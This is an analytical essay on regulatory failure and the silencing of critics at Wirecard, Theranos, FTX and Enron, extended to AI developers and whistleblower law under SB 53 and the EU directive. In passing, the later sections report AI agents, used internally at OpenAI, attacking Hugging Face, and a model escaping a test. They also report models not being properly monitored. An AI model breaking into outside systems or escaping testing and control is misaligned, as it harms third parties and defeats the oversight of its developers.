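American regulators were slow to examine Enron, Theranos and FTX. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, went further and acted against people who accused Wirecard of fraud. In 2019 it banned new bets against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists. That September, Chancellor Angela Merkel promoted Wirecard's plans on a visit to China.

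German law split the job of checking Wirecard's accounts between two bodies, and each had reasons to wait for the other. Officials may also have favoured a successful German company.

### The early warnings

Many of the people who first doubted Wirecard were short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. They profit if the share price falls, so they have a good reason to look for fraud, but also a reason to exaggerate what they find.

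Wirecard learned to exploit that doubt in 2008, when the chairman of a shareholders' association questioned its links to illegal online gambling. His deputy turned out to have secretly bet against the shares, and the public lost interest in the gambling links. *Sondervotum, Kapitel A* (FDP, Linke, Grüne, 2021), a dissenting report by three opposition parties in the German parliament, the Bundestag, describes the episode. From then on, Wirecard often answered criticism by attacking the critics' motives.

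In April 2015 Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* began a series of blog articles on Wirecard's accounting. In February 2016 short sellers using the name Zatarra published about 100 pages of allegations, mainly of money laundering. The next month BaFin began investigating the short sellers rather than Wirecard, on suspicion of manipulating the share price.

Wirecard's complaints were shared more widely within BaFin than criticism of the company was. Its finance chief, Burkhard Ley, called Jochem Damberg, who supervised Wirecard's bank, to complain about the falling share price. Damberg told BaFin's securities department that hedge funds might be behind the fall. He did not pass on a memo by a supervisor at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, summarising McCrum's articles. He testified that he had thought the department already knew of the allegations.

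The securities department told the finance ministry that the suspects in the Zatarra case might belong to an "insider ring" because they were mostly Israeli and British citizens. Nationality is not evidence of market manipulation, and the FDP, Linke and Grüne saw antisemitic and anti-British prejudice in the remark.

### The ban on short selling

On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts. Wirecard's shares fell sharply, and two days later BaFin began another investigation into possible manipulation by short sellers.

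In mid-February, prosecutors in Munich passed BaFin an allegation from Wirecard that *Financial Times* staff had tried to bribe the news agency Bloomberg to join the negative coverage, and that Bloomberg wanted €6 million from Wirecard to refuse. The main witnesses were Wirecard's Jan Marsalek and a British drug dealer with a conviction for money laundering. According to the FDP, Linke and Grüne, the prosecutors had not checked the allegation before forwarding it.

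Within a few hours, Bundesbank staff wrote an opinion that clearly opposed a ban. Two of the bank's senior officials held it back after contact with Elisabeth Roegele, BaFin's head of securities supervision, so it never entered BaFin's files.

BaFin announced the ban on Monday 18 February. Until 18 April, nobody could open or increase a net short position in Wirecard, according to BaFin's *Wirecard AG* (2019). An investor has a net short position when their bets on a fall in the share price outweigh any shares they own. Existing positions could stay in place. BaFin argued that new ones could cause uncertainty about the share price and affect the wider market, the Associated Press (2019) reported.

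BaFin notified the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) the day before the ban, and ESMA supported it. The fall in Wirecard's shares was a "serious threat to market confidence in Germany", according to the statement quoted in Oman Observer's *Germany bans speculative attacks on Wirecard stock*. But ESMA had about a day to decide and had to rely largely on what BaFin told it. A share price ought to fall when there is credible evidence of forgery, so the fall alone did not show that anything was wrong with the market.

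The ban cost short sellers, who were right about Wirecard, $450 million on paper in two days (Celarier, 2019, *Ban on Wirecard Short Sales Cost Short Sellers $450 Million*). Other investors took the ban as a sign that the German authorities trusted the company. Later that year, Wirecard raised €1.4 billion by selling a bond and a convertible bond, which lenders can exchange for shares.

### The complaint against journalists and BaFin's own trades

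On 10 April 2019 BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers and two *Financial Times* journalists, McCrum and Stefania Palma. It suspected that the short sellers had known when critical articles would appear. A regulator could properly investigate such a leak, but the leak would not make the articles false. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, more than two months after Wirecard had collapsed.

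Meanwhile, some BaFin employees were trading in Wirecard. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), which examined how Germany supervised the company's accounts, found that these employees included members of the team that investigates market abuse. An official who owns shares in a company has a reason to disbelieve bad news about it. BaFin replied that only a very small proportion of the team had traded, that managers had reviewed each trade, and that nobody directly responsible for supervising Wirecard had taken part.

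Those reviews were meant to catch the misuse of inside information. BaFin did not learn from them which shares its staff owned, because it kept no up-to-date record of their holdings. In January 2021 BaFin reported one of its employees to prosecutors on suspicion of insider trading in Wirecard.

### Help in China

Wirecard wanted to enter the Chinese payments market, which was largely closed to foreign companies. In January 2019 the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, held talks in Beijing that ended with a joint statement welcoming German payment companies to operate throughout China. The finance ministry said China had asked for this passage. But a week before the talks, a German embassy official had written in an email to Ley that the Chinese might agree to "your wish" for such wording. Scholz testified that he did not remember the matter.

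Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a former defence minister whose consulting firm worked for Wirecard, met Merkel in September 2019, shortly before she flew to China. He then emailed her economic adviser, Lars-Hendrik Röller, with suggestions on how to present the company's case. Merkel raised Wirecard with her hosts, and Röller told Guttenberg that he would continue to support the matter.

By then, the accusations against Wirecard had been in the news for months. Wolfgang Schmidt, a senior finance ministry official who also helped Wirecard in China, told the Bundestag that excluding every company under investigation would have left about a third of the chancellor's plane empty.

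Merkel testified that Wirecard had received no special treatment, according to the Daily Herald. Heads of government routinely promote their countries' companies abroad, and she apparently did not know that Guttenberg had a business interest. The FDP, Linke and Grüne thought her office should have guessed that he did, since his firm advertised its political expertise. The trip is good evidence that Wirecard had access to the chancellery, but it doesn't show that anyone there told BaFin to treat the company leniently.

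### How each supervisor waited for the other

Germany had reformed its checks on company accounts after a series of scandals that included Enron. From 2005, a private association, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, examined listed companies' accounts first. Companies took part voluntarily, and the panel relied mainly on sending them questions. BaFin could ask for an examination, but it could take one over only if the company refused to cooperate or rejected the findings, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about the panel's work.

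This arrangement was suited to finding honest mistakes, because an accountant who has misread a rule will usually explain the calculation when asked. But the panel's president, Edgar Ernst, testified that its methods could not expose a fraud when the people answering the questions were committing it.

BaFin asked the panel on 15 February 2019 to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. Six weeks later, the *Financial Times* questioned whether the business with partner companies existed on the scale Wirecard claimed. The panel and BaFin did not add that business to the examination until 30 October. By then KPMG's investigation was under way, and the panel had decided to wait for the result.

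BaFin was therefore waiting for the panel, which was waiting for KPMG, which was waiting for documents from Wirecard and its partners. BaFin needed substantial doubts to step in, and it did not think it had them. It could hardly judge, because it had not asked the panel for enough detail and the panel often cited its duty of confidentiality. When Wirecard filed for insolvency, 16 months after BaFin had requested the examination, the panel still had not finished it.

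The two bodies also disagreed about who should deal with suspected fraud. Both had a legal duty to report suspected accounting crimes to prosecutors, but both believed they needed strong evidence first. ESMA concluded that they might have lacked the power to obtain that evidence from auditors and others. BaFin reported the false bank documents to prosecutors on 18 June 2020, after EY told it about them.

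Some of the failures were unrelated to the division of work. In 2016 the panel closed a routine examination of Wirecard's 2014 accounts without finding an error, three months after a whistleblower wrote to it. ESMA thought the panel should have followed up such allegations more thoroughly. Neither the panel nor BaFin picked Wirecard's 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for examination when they came out. BaFin's accounting team sometimes missed articles critical of Wirecard, even when they had caused a large fall in its share price.

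A shortage of staff does not explain this, though it is a plausible excuse for the SEC's neglect of Enron. ESMA judged that the panel and BaFin both had enough skilled people for the job. It did not assess the short-selling ban, which it had approved.

### What the Bundestag inquiry concluded

The Bundestag opened an inquiry in October 2020. Its mandate included examining whether the government had hindered reporting on Wirecard or given the company special treatment, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2020). The inquiry published its final report in June 2021, three months before an election in which Scholz was the Social Democrats' candidate for chancellor.

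The parties blamed different institutions. According to DW's *Wirecard probe* (2021), the Christian Democrat Matthias Hauer said that BaFin and Scholz's ministry had been in a "deep supervisory sleep", while the Social Democrat Cansel Kiziltepe stressed that EY should have noticed the fraud.

The FDP, Linke and Grüne went furthest, blaming a longing for a digital national champion, a company whose success a government treats as the country's own. Germany had few large technology companies, and Wirecard seemed to be one. The parties also described a siege mentality in which officials distrusted foreign critics more than they distrusted Wirecard. As opposition parties, they had an interest in blaming the government, but much of their evidence came from officials' own emails and testimony.

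Merkel partly agreed with them. She told the inquiry that, in hindsight, German officials had not been objective enough, and suggested that the 2008 financial crisis had made them sceptical of British and American financial experts.

DW reported that Scholz denied responsibility and argued that most of the crime had taken place before he became minister in 2018. That is a fair answer about the false accounts, but the ban and the complaint against journalists came in 2019. His ministry learned the reasons for the ban two days after it took effect and let it stand. Scholz also said the system had been badly equipped to deal with such a serious criminal attack, and he promoted a law to reform it.

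### Favouritism or divided duties?

The divided system explains much of why nobody exposed the false accounts. Its weaknesses would have helped any dishonest company, and the panel missed the problems in the 2014 accounts well before Wirecard joined the DAX.

BaFin's need for the panel to examine accounts does not explain the ban or the complaint. BaFin could decide on both without the panel, and it chose to act on weak evidence. Nor does its direct power over short sellers explain why it pursued them and not Wirecard, because its powers against market manipulation also covered false statements by the company. According to the FDP, Linke and Grüne, the unit responsible for checking Wirecard's public denials did nothing until after KPMG's report in April 2020.

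Felix Hufeld, BaFin's president at the time, testified that from early 2019 the agency no longer saw Wirecard purely as an innocent victim. BaFin asked for the accounts to be examined, but it accused journalists of a crime ten weeks after the first *Financial Times* article of 2019 and took far longer to test the company's answers to their reporting.

There is less evidence that ministers ordered any of this. BaFin sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard, sometimes before BaFin acted, which gave the ministry a chance to intervene. ESMA found no sign that the ministry had tried to influence BaFin, but it did not have a full record of their telephone calls. The most likely explanation is that BaFin's officials believed Wirecard's story about its enemies, and so favoured the company whether or not anybody told them to protect it.

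### Are AI developers national champions?

The American government treats AI as a national project. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, with Sam Altman beside him at the White House. That July, his administration published an AI strategy called "Winning the Race", in which China was the main rival, and he signed an order to speed up permits for large data centres. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each that summer.

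This support is much larger than anything Wirecard received, and it gives officials similar reasons to dislike bad news. An agency that relies on a company's models may not want another agency to find them unsafe. Anyone who exposes a problem at an American developer can also expect to be accused of helping China, much as Wirecard's critics appeared to be helping foreign hedge funds.

But being important to the government did not protect Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of its models. Unlike Germany, which had only one company like Wirecard, the United States has several leading AI developers and can punish one without giving up its lead in AI.

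The dispute with the Pentagon is weaker evidence that officials would investigate a developer's false claims. It concerned how the military could use the models, not whether Anthropic had told the truth about them. A government might treat a company harshly for defying it and still protect one that cooperates.

A state would come closer to protecting an AI developer as Germany protected Wirecard if it acted against the developer's critics, for example by banning short selling of its shares, or by opening a criminal investigation of a journalist, whistleblower or third-party evaluator on the company's word. Government contracts, permits and praise are not by themselves this kind of protection. Investigating a critic can be legitimate, so it also matters whether the authorities examine the critic's allegations against the company just as seriously.

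The nearest known case involves Musk's companies. In May 2025, while Musk was still working for the administration, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Media Matters, a campaign group. The group had reported on advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts on X, which was part of xAI by the time of the demand. The commission said it was looking into whether such groups had organised illegal advertising boycotts. In August a federal judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The criticism concerned X's advertising rather than xAI's models or finances. No American agency is publicly known to have acted in this way on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

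## How were employees and critics silenced, from Theranos to OpenAI?

At all four companies, some employees raised concerns internally before the public learned of the fraud. Theranos and Wirecard used lawyers and private investigators against their critics, and BaFin filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had criticized Wirecard. FTX paid settlements to people who complained, and Enron commissioned an inquiry so narrow that it was unlikely to find anything.

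### Separate teams and threats of lawsuits at Theranos

In Theranos's early years, Elizabeth Holmes discouraged the engineers who built the device from talking directly to the chemists who designed the tests. Later, the company kept its own devices in one laboratory room and conventional analysers in another, and many employees could enter only one of the rooms. An employee who saw a bad result could not easily tell whether one machine was faulty or the whole technology, although a company may have good reason to limit who knows about an invention.

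Tyler Shultz, a grandson of the director George Shultz, and his colleague Erika Cheung were recent graduates working at Theranos. They noticed that the devices often failed quality checks, in which staff test a sample whose correct value they already know, and that staff threw out inconvenient readings as outliers. Shultz wrote to Holmes in 2014, and Ramesh Balwani replied with a long, insulting email. Shultz and Cheung both resigned at about that time.

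Shultz and Cheung had both signed confidentiality agreements. In 2015 Theranos suspected them of talking to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, and lawyers from David Boies's firm accused them of revealing trade secrets and threatened to sue. When Shultz went to his grandfather's house to discuss the matter, two of the lawyers were waiting there. They pressed him for months to sign a statement about his contacts with the reporter. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. The lawyers' letter to Cheung reached her at a temporary address that almost nobody knew, so she concluded that someone was following her.

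Some of this pressure worked. Doctors in Arizona who had told Carreyrou about inaccurate results withdrew their statements after Theranos visited them. Holmes also asked Rupert Murdoch to stop the article. He had invested about $125 million in Theranos and controlled the *Journal*'s parent company, but he declined. Cheung complained to federal laboratory inspectors in September 2015, shortly before they visited Theranos.

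### Wirecard's investigators and lawyers

In 2018, colleagues told Pav Gill, Wirecard's senior lawyer in Singapore, that a finance manager there was forging contracts. Gill brought in an outside law firm, which found evidence of possible forgery. The inquiry stalled after Jan Marsalek became involved, and Gill left under pressure that September, keeping copies of the documents. His mother contacted journalists on his behalf, and the files became the basis for the *Financial Times* articles of early 2019.

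Wirecard's critics in London had been under surveillance for years by then. Matthew Earl, one of the two short sellers behind the Zatarra report of 2016, has said that investigators followed him and that he received a hand-delivered letter from Wirecard's lawyers accusing him of conspiracy. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that hackers had also targeted journalists and investors who had criticised the company, but it did not establish who had hired them.

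In March 2019 Wirecard sued the *Financial Times* in Munich, accusing it of misusing business secrets. That summer, private investigators secretly recorded a London businessman who boasted that he knew when the paper's next critical article would appear. Wirecard presented the recording as proof that reporters were colluding with short sellers. The paper had a law firm investigate its journalists, and the firm found no collusion. The article, on Wirecard's partner companies, came out in October. Even a false accusation of this kind can help a company, because a careful newspaper will investigate it before publishing anything more.

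### Settlements at FTX and a narrow inquiry at Enron

FTX paid more than $25 million to seven whistleblowers, most of it to five of them, according to the bankruptcy examiner Robert Cleary. FTX did not investigate the allegations properly before paying, and a settlement usually binds the employee to silence. Companies also often settle complaints they believe are unfounded, because a lawsuit takes money and management time.

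FTX also used threats. Brett Harrison, who ran its American exchange, complained in 2022 about how Sam Bankman-Fried and his deputies managed the group. He later said he was told to retract the complaint and sign an apology drafted for him, or Bankman-Fried would destroy his reputation. He resigned instead. Also in 2022, employees of LedgerX found the code that let Alameda's balance fall below zero, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023. The risk officer who raised the matter lost her job in August 2022, though her warning may not have been the reason.

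Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president who worked for Andrew Fastow, wrote to Kenneth Lay in August 2001, the day after Jeffrey Skilling resigned as chief executive. She warned that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals", and later met Lay. Within days, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, which had advised on some of the deals she questioned, told Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron did not dismiss her, but it hired the same firm to investigate her claims.

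Vinson & Elkins set out the limits of its inquiry in its report, which is reproduced in *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002). Watkins had asked for independent lawyers and auditors to examine the deals in detail, but the firm agreed to determine only whether she had raised new facts that would justify a wider investigation. It formally interviewed nine Enron employees, including Watkins, and two Arthur Andersen partners. It did not interview any former Enron employees or any outsiders connected with Fastow's LJM partnerships.

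Andersen told the lawyers that two of Watkins's allegations would affect the accounting if they were true. She had heard that Skilling had promised Fastow that LJM would never lose money on a deal with Enron. She had also heard that LJM had recovered its whole investment in the Raptors through a cash fee. Fastow denied any such promise. He and Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, said that LJM received a fee of at most $250,000 a year for managing each Raptor. But they volunteered that each Raptor's first transaction had returned at least LJM's initial investment.

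Watkins had the wrong name for the payment but was right that LJM had its money back. The lawyers had this information but accepted Andersen's assurance that it did not affect the accounting, because they had agreed not to question Andersen's work. They also noted that Watkins had no first-hand knowledge of either allegation. Many whistleblowers lack such knowledge, which is one reason to investigate. Fastow testified in 2006 that he had kept a written list of secret promises to protect LJM from losses.

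Enron also put pressure on people outside the company. In August 2001 Chung Wu, a broker at UBS PaineWebber in Houston, emailed clients advising them to sell Enron shares. Enron complained to PaineWebber, which had a contract to manage Enron employees' share options. PaineWebber dismissed Wu the same day, saying he had broken its rules on emailing clients.

### Who exposed the frauds

Journalists helped expose all four frauds, but they relied on different kinds of sources. Carreyrou's first source inside Theranos was its former laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, and Shultz and Cheung confirmed much of his account. At Wirecard, Gill's documents and the short sellers' research came before KPMG's inquiry and EY's refusal to approve the accounts. CoinDesk obtained a leaked balance sheet from Alameda, and customers' withdrawal requests then completed the exposure of the fraud at FTX.

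Enron's public filings gave outsiders more information. The short seller Jim Chanos began betting against the company in late 2000, and Bethany McLean of *Fortune* questioned its share price in March 2001. That October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's partnerships. Watkins is the best-known Enron whistleblower, but the public first saw her letter in January 2002, after the bankruptcy.

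Employees and journalists also mattered in a much larger sample. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) identifies who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 percent of the cases, industry regulators and the media for 13 percent each, auditors for 10 percent and the SEC for 7 percent. An earlier draft put employees at 19 percent, industry regulators at 16 percent, the media and auditors at 14 percent each and the SEC at 6 percent. The shares depend somewhat on which cases are included and how they are classified, but employees came first among these groups in both versions.

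Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, which is rather low given that they have better information than anyone else. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported having been dismissed, pushed out or given significantly different duties as a result. Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to come forward. Under American law, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent elsewhere. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because industries differ in other ways too. Dyck and colleagues did not find that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

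The study can include only frauds that somebody eventually exposed. If intimidation works completely, the case never enters the data.

### Trade secrets and concealment

Theranos and Wirecard accused their critics of revealing business secrets, and AI developers have real secrets to protect. A competitor that obtained a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could copy years of expensive work. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about Grok before taking a job at OpenAI. If the accusation is true, a confidentiality agreement was serving its proper purpose of protecting such secrets.

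A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not have it. Theranos had a different reason to hide that it ran most of its tests on other companies' machines, since patients and investors would have objected. Some information is both commercially valuable and evidence of wrongdoing. For example, a report on how a model escaped from a test may also describe a new training method. The law deals with this partly by controlling who receives the information. Since 2016, American employees have not been liable under trade secrets law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

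A confidentiality agreement looks more like concealment if it has no exception for reports to the authorities, covers opinions as well as facts, or forbids people to mention that it exists, because none of these features is needed to keep a secret from a competitor.

### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement covered opinions, and even criticism based on public information, and it required signatories to keep its existence secret. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

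Companies that want a departing employee's silence more commonly offer extra pay for it. Suppose an employee has earned $1 million of equity and the company offers another $50,000 for a promise not to criticise it. Refusing that offer would cost the employee $50,000, whereas refusing under OpenAI's terms could have cost the $1 million already earned.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million. Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's article, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that contained such provisions and had his signature. Executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so the signature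 does not prove that he knew, but it does show that the terms were part of the company's formal structure and not just something an overzealous lawyer had added to a standard form.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. The fact that nobody had lost equity is a weak defence of the earlier terms, because the threat of losing it could keep people quiet without ever being carried out.

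In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting violations of securities law.

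Anthropic used similar promises more narrowly. After a critic raised the matter on the forum LessWrong in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them that June. He also said that people who had signed were free to say so, that some agreements had been unclear about this, and that Anthropic would not enforce the promise against anyone who raised safety concerns. Employees who wanted severance pay still had a financial reason to stay silent, but they risked much less by refusing to sign than employees at OpenAI did.

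Of the other developers, Meta has gone furthest in publicly enforcing such an agreement. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir, under her 2017 severance agreement. The book still became a bestseller, and she testified to the Senate that April. SpaceX fired several employees in 2022 after they circulated a letter criticising Elon Musk's behaviour. Officials at the federal labour board accused the company of unlawful retaliation in 2024. SpaceX denied this and sued to have the board's structure declared unconstitutional.

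### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has also used its legal dispute with Musk to demand documents from outside critics. By October 2025, at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised the company had received subpoenas. These are legally binding demands for evidence, which a party to a lawsuit can send to people outside the case.

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that had co-sponsored SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Legislators were still considering the bill. OpenAI requested his private messages about SB 53 as well as information about Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding such groups. Calvin said that Musk was not funding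 Encode.

Kwon's answer justifies asking about Musk's money, but it is less convincing as a reason to request messages about a state law, which had little to do with the lawsuit. Responding to a subpoena can also be expensive for a group with only a few employees, whatever the sender intends. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, another of the groups, said that insurers had refused to cover it because of the subpoena it received. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. His post suggests that employees could still criticize the company, though he evidently did not take that for granted.

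### The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI's treatment of its researchers became a political issue in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October the company announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all been posting about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks. Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

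OpenAI reportedly dismissed three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The three published a letter a week later. They say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source of a news article about security concerns over OpenAI's model Astra (KSL, 2026, *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*).

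In its main public response, on 9 October, OpenAI said that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the company's statement that the three had violated clear policies.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They called the three dismissed researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They repeated the company's stated reason for the dismissals, but also asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

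The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers had criticised OpenAI openly before their dismissal, which supports its claim that criticism was not the reason. Disappearing messages also erase the record a company would need to find out what someone had shared. But many people use them routinely for privacy, and OpenAI has not said what information left the company. Its remaining staff therefore cannot tell what they are allowed to share, and the cautious ones may stop talking to outside evaluators, who often need such conversations to learn what to ask for.

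OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about weak security. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company could prove whether her dismissal was retaliation.

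In Casar's letter, the lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned OpenAI executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Unlike Lay at Enron, they could have established the facts without an inquiry, by checking the monitoring themselves.

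### What the law now protects

California and the European Union now protect some people who report dangers at AI developers. California's SB 53, whose whistleblower section is available on FindLaw, became law in September 2025. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, as Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for AI workers.

| | California's SB 53 | EU law |
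|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only when they report a breach of law | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, if EU law governs their working relationship |
| What they can report | A catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | A suspected breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to act | The company's internal channel or a public authority |
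| Can they go public? | Not protected by this law | Yes, in limited cases, such as imminent danger or a failure to act on an earlier report |
| Who must prove the reason for a dismissal | The employer, once the employee shows that the report contributed to it | The employer |

SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports, so it would override an OpenAI-style exit agreement if a researcher wanted to warn the attorney general. It does not generally forbid a company from paying an employee not to criticise it in public. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and inform directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to inform a director accused of wrongdoing, which makes a cover-up harder.

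SB 53 sets a high threshold for protecting employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that such harms are hard to estimate in advance, so employees unsure whether the law protects them may stay silent. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover reports of a danger to a single person.

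An employee's advance warning of the Hugging Face break-in might well have fallen below this threshold, since the break-in killed nobody and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion of damage. The employee would have had a stronger case reporting that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal, but would have needed to know what the framework required.

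California's SB 53 does not protect contractors who blow the whistle, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Amendments removed contractors from the bill and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. LawAI notes that the state can fine a company only $10,000 per violation for retaliating against a whistleblower. Employees can also sue for damages, which might deter a large developer more. The law offers them no reward for speaking up, and many own company shares that would probably lose value if they did.

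SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators either. If one of the dismissed OpenAI researchers had warned someone at Redwood Research of a catastrophic risk, the law would not have protected that conversation. One argument for this limit is that an evaluator may have no duty to keep a developer's secrets and no power to order the developer to stop. But the law does protect reports to California's attorney general, who also lacks clear authority to intervene if creating the risk breaks no law.

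Several federal proposals would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public without requiring 50 casualties. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Their amendment would also cover contractors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month.

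EU law protects more people and allows more ways to report. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, accepts anonymous reports and can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Whistleblowers may reveal a trade secret if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. The Theranos and Wirecard cases show the need for a similar distinction between exposing wrongdoing and leaking trade secrets.

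The directive still requires a suspected breach of EU law, so a danger that the AI Act does not address may fall outside it. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether it covers risks from a model that a developer uses only internally, which is how OpenAI was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The directive also excludes some national security matters, and countries have implemented its rules on public disclosure differently. Most importantly for the American developers, a researcher in San Francisco on a Californian contract would normally have to rely on SB 53 instead.

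## How does a grand mission shield misconduct?

Theranos and Wirecard used lawyers and investigators against people who asked questions, but many others never asked because they believed in the companies' missions. A mission narrative is the public story that a company exists to do great good beyond making money. Honest companies tell such stories too, but they become dangerous when people accept them in place of evidence.

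### How Enron, Theranos and Wirecard used their stories

Enron said that free markets would break up the old energy monopolies and lower prices for customers. In 2001, during California's electricity crisis, the PBS programme *Frontline* asked Jeffrey Skilling about the company's role, and he said Enron was working for open, competitive markets and was "on the side of angels". His answer was persuasive partly because California had designed its new market badly. But Enron's traders were exploiting those flaws at the time, whether or not Skilling knew the details.

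Elizabeth Holmes promised cheap, painless blood tests that would find diseases early, so that fewer people would have to "say goodbye too soon". In October 2015, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Theranos relied on other companies' machines. Holmes disputed the article that evening in an interview with the television host Jim Cramer, and said that when you try to change things, "first they think you're crazy, then they fight you". Anyone who accepted that could take criticism as a sign that Theranos was succeeding.

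Markus Braun predicted the end of cash and presented Wirecard as the European company that would lead the change. On 24 April 2019, the *Financial Times* reported that three obscure partners generated almost all of Wirecard's profit. The same day, Wirecard announced that the Japanese technology group SoftBank would arrange a €900 million investment and help it expand in Asia. The share price rose, although the announcement did nothing to explain who the partners' customers were. At FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's promise to give away his fortune also encouraged trust.

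### Believers who do not check

A mission attracts people who share it. In a 2019 field experiment, the economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a data-entry business and varied what they told job-seekers. Describing the work as socially useful brought in 25 percent more applicants, and the people it attracted were more productive and made fewer mistakes.

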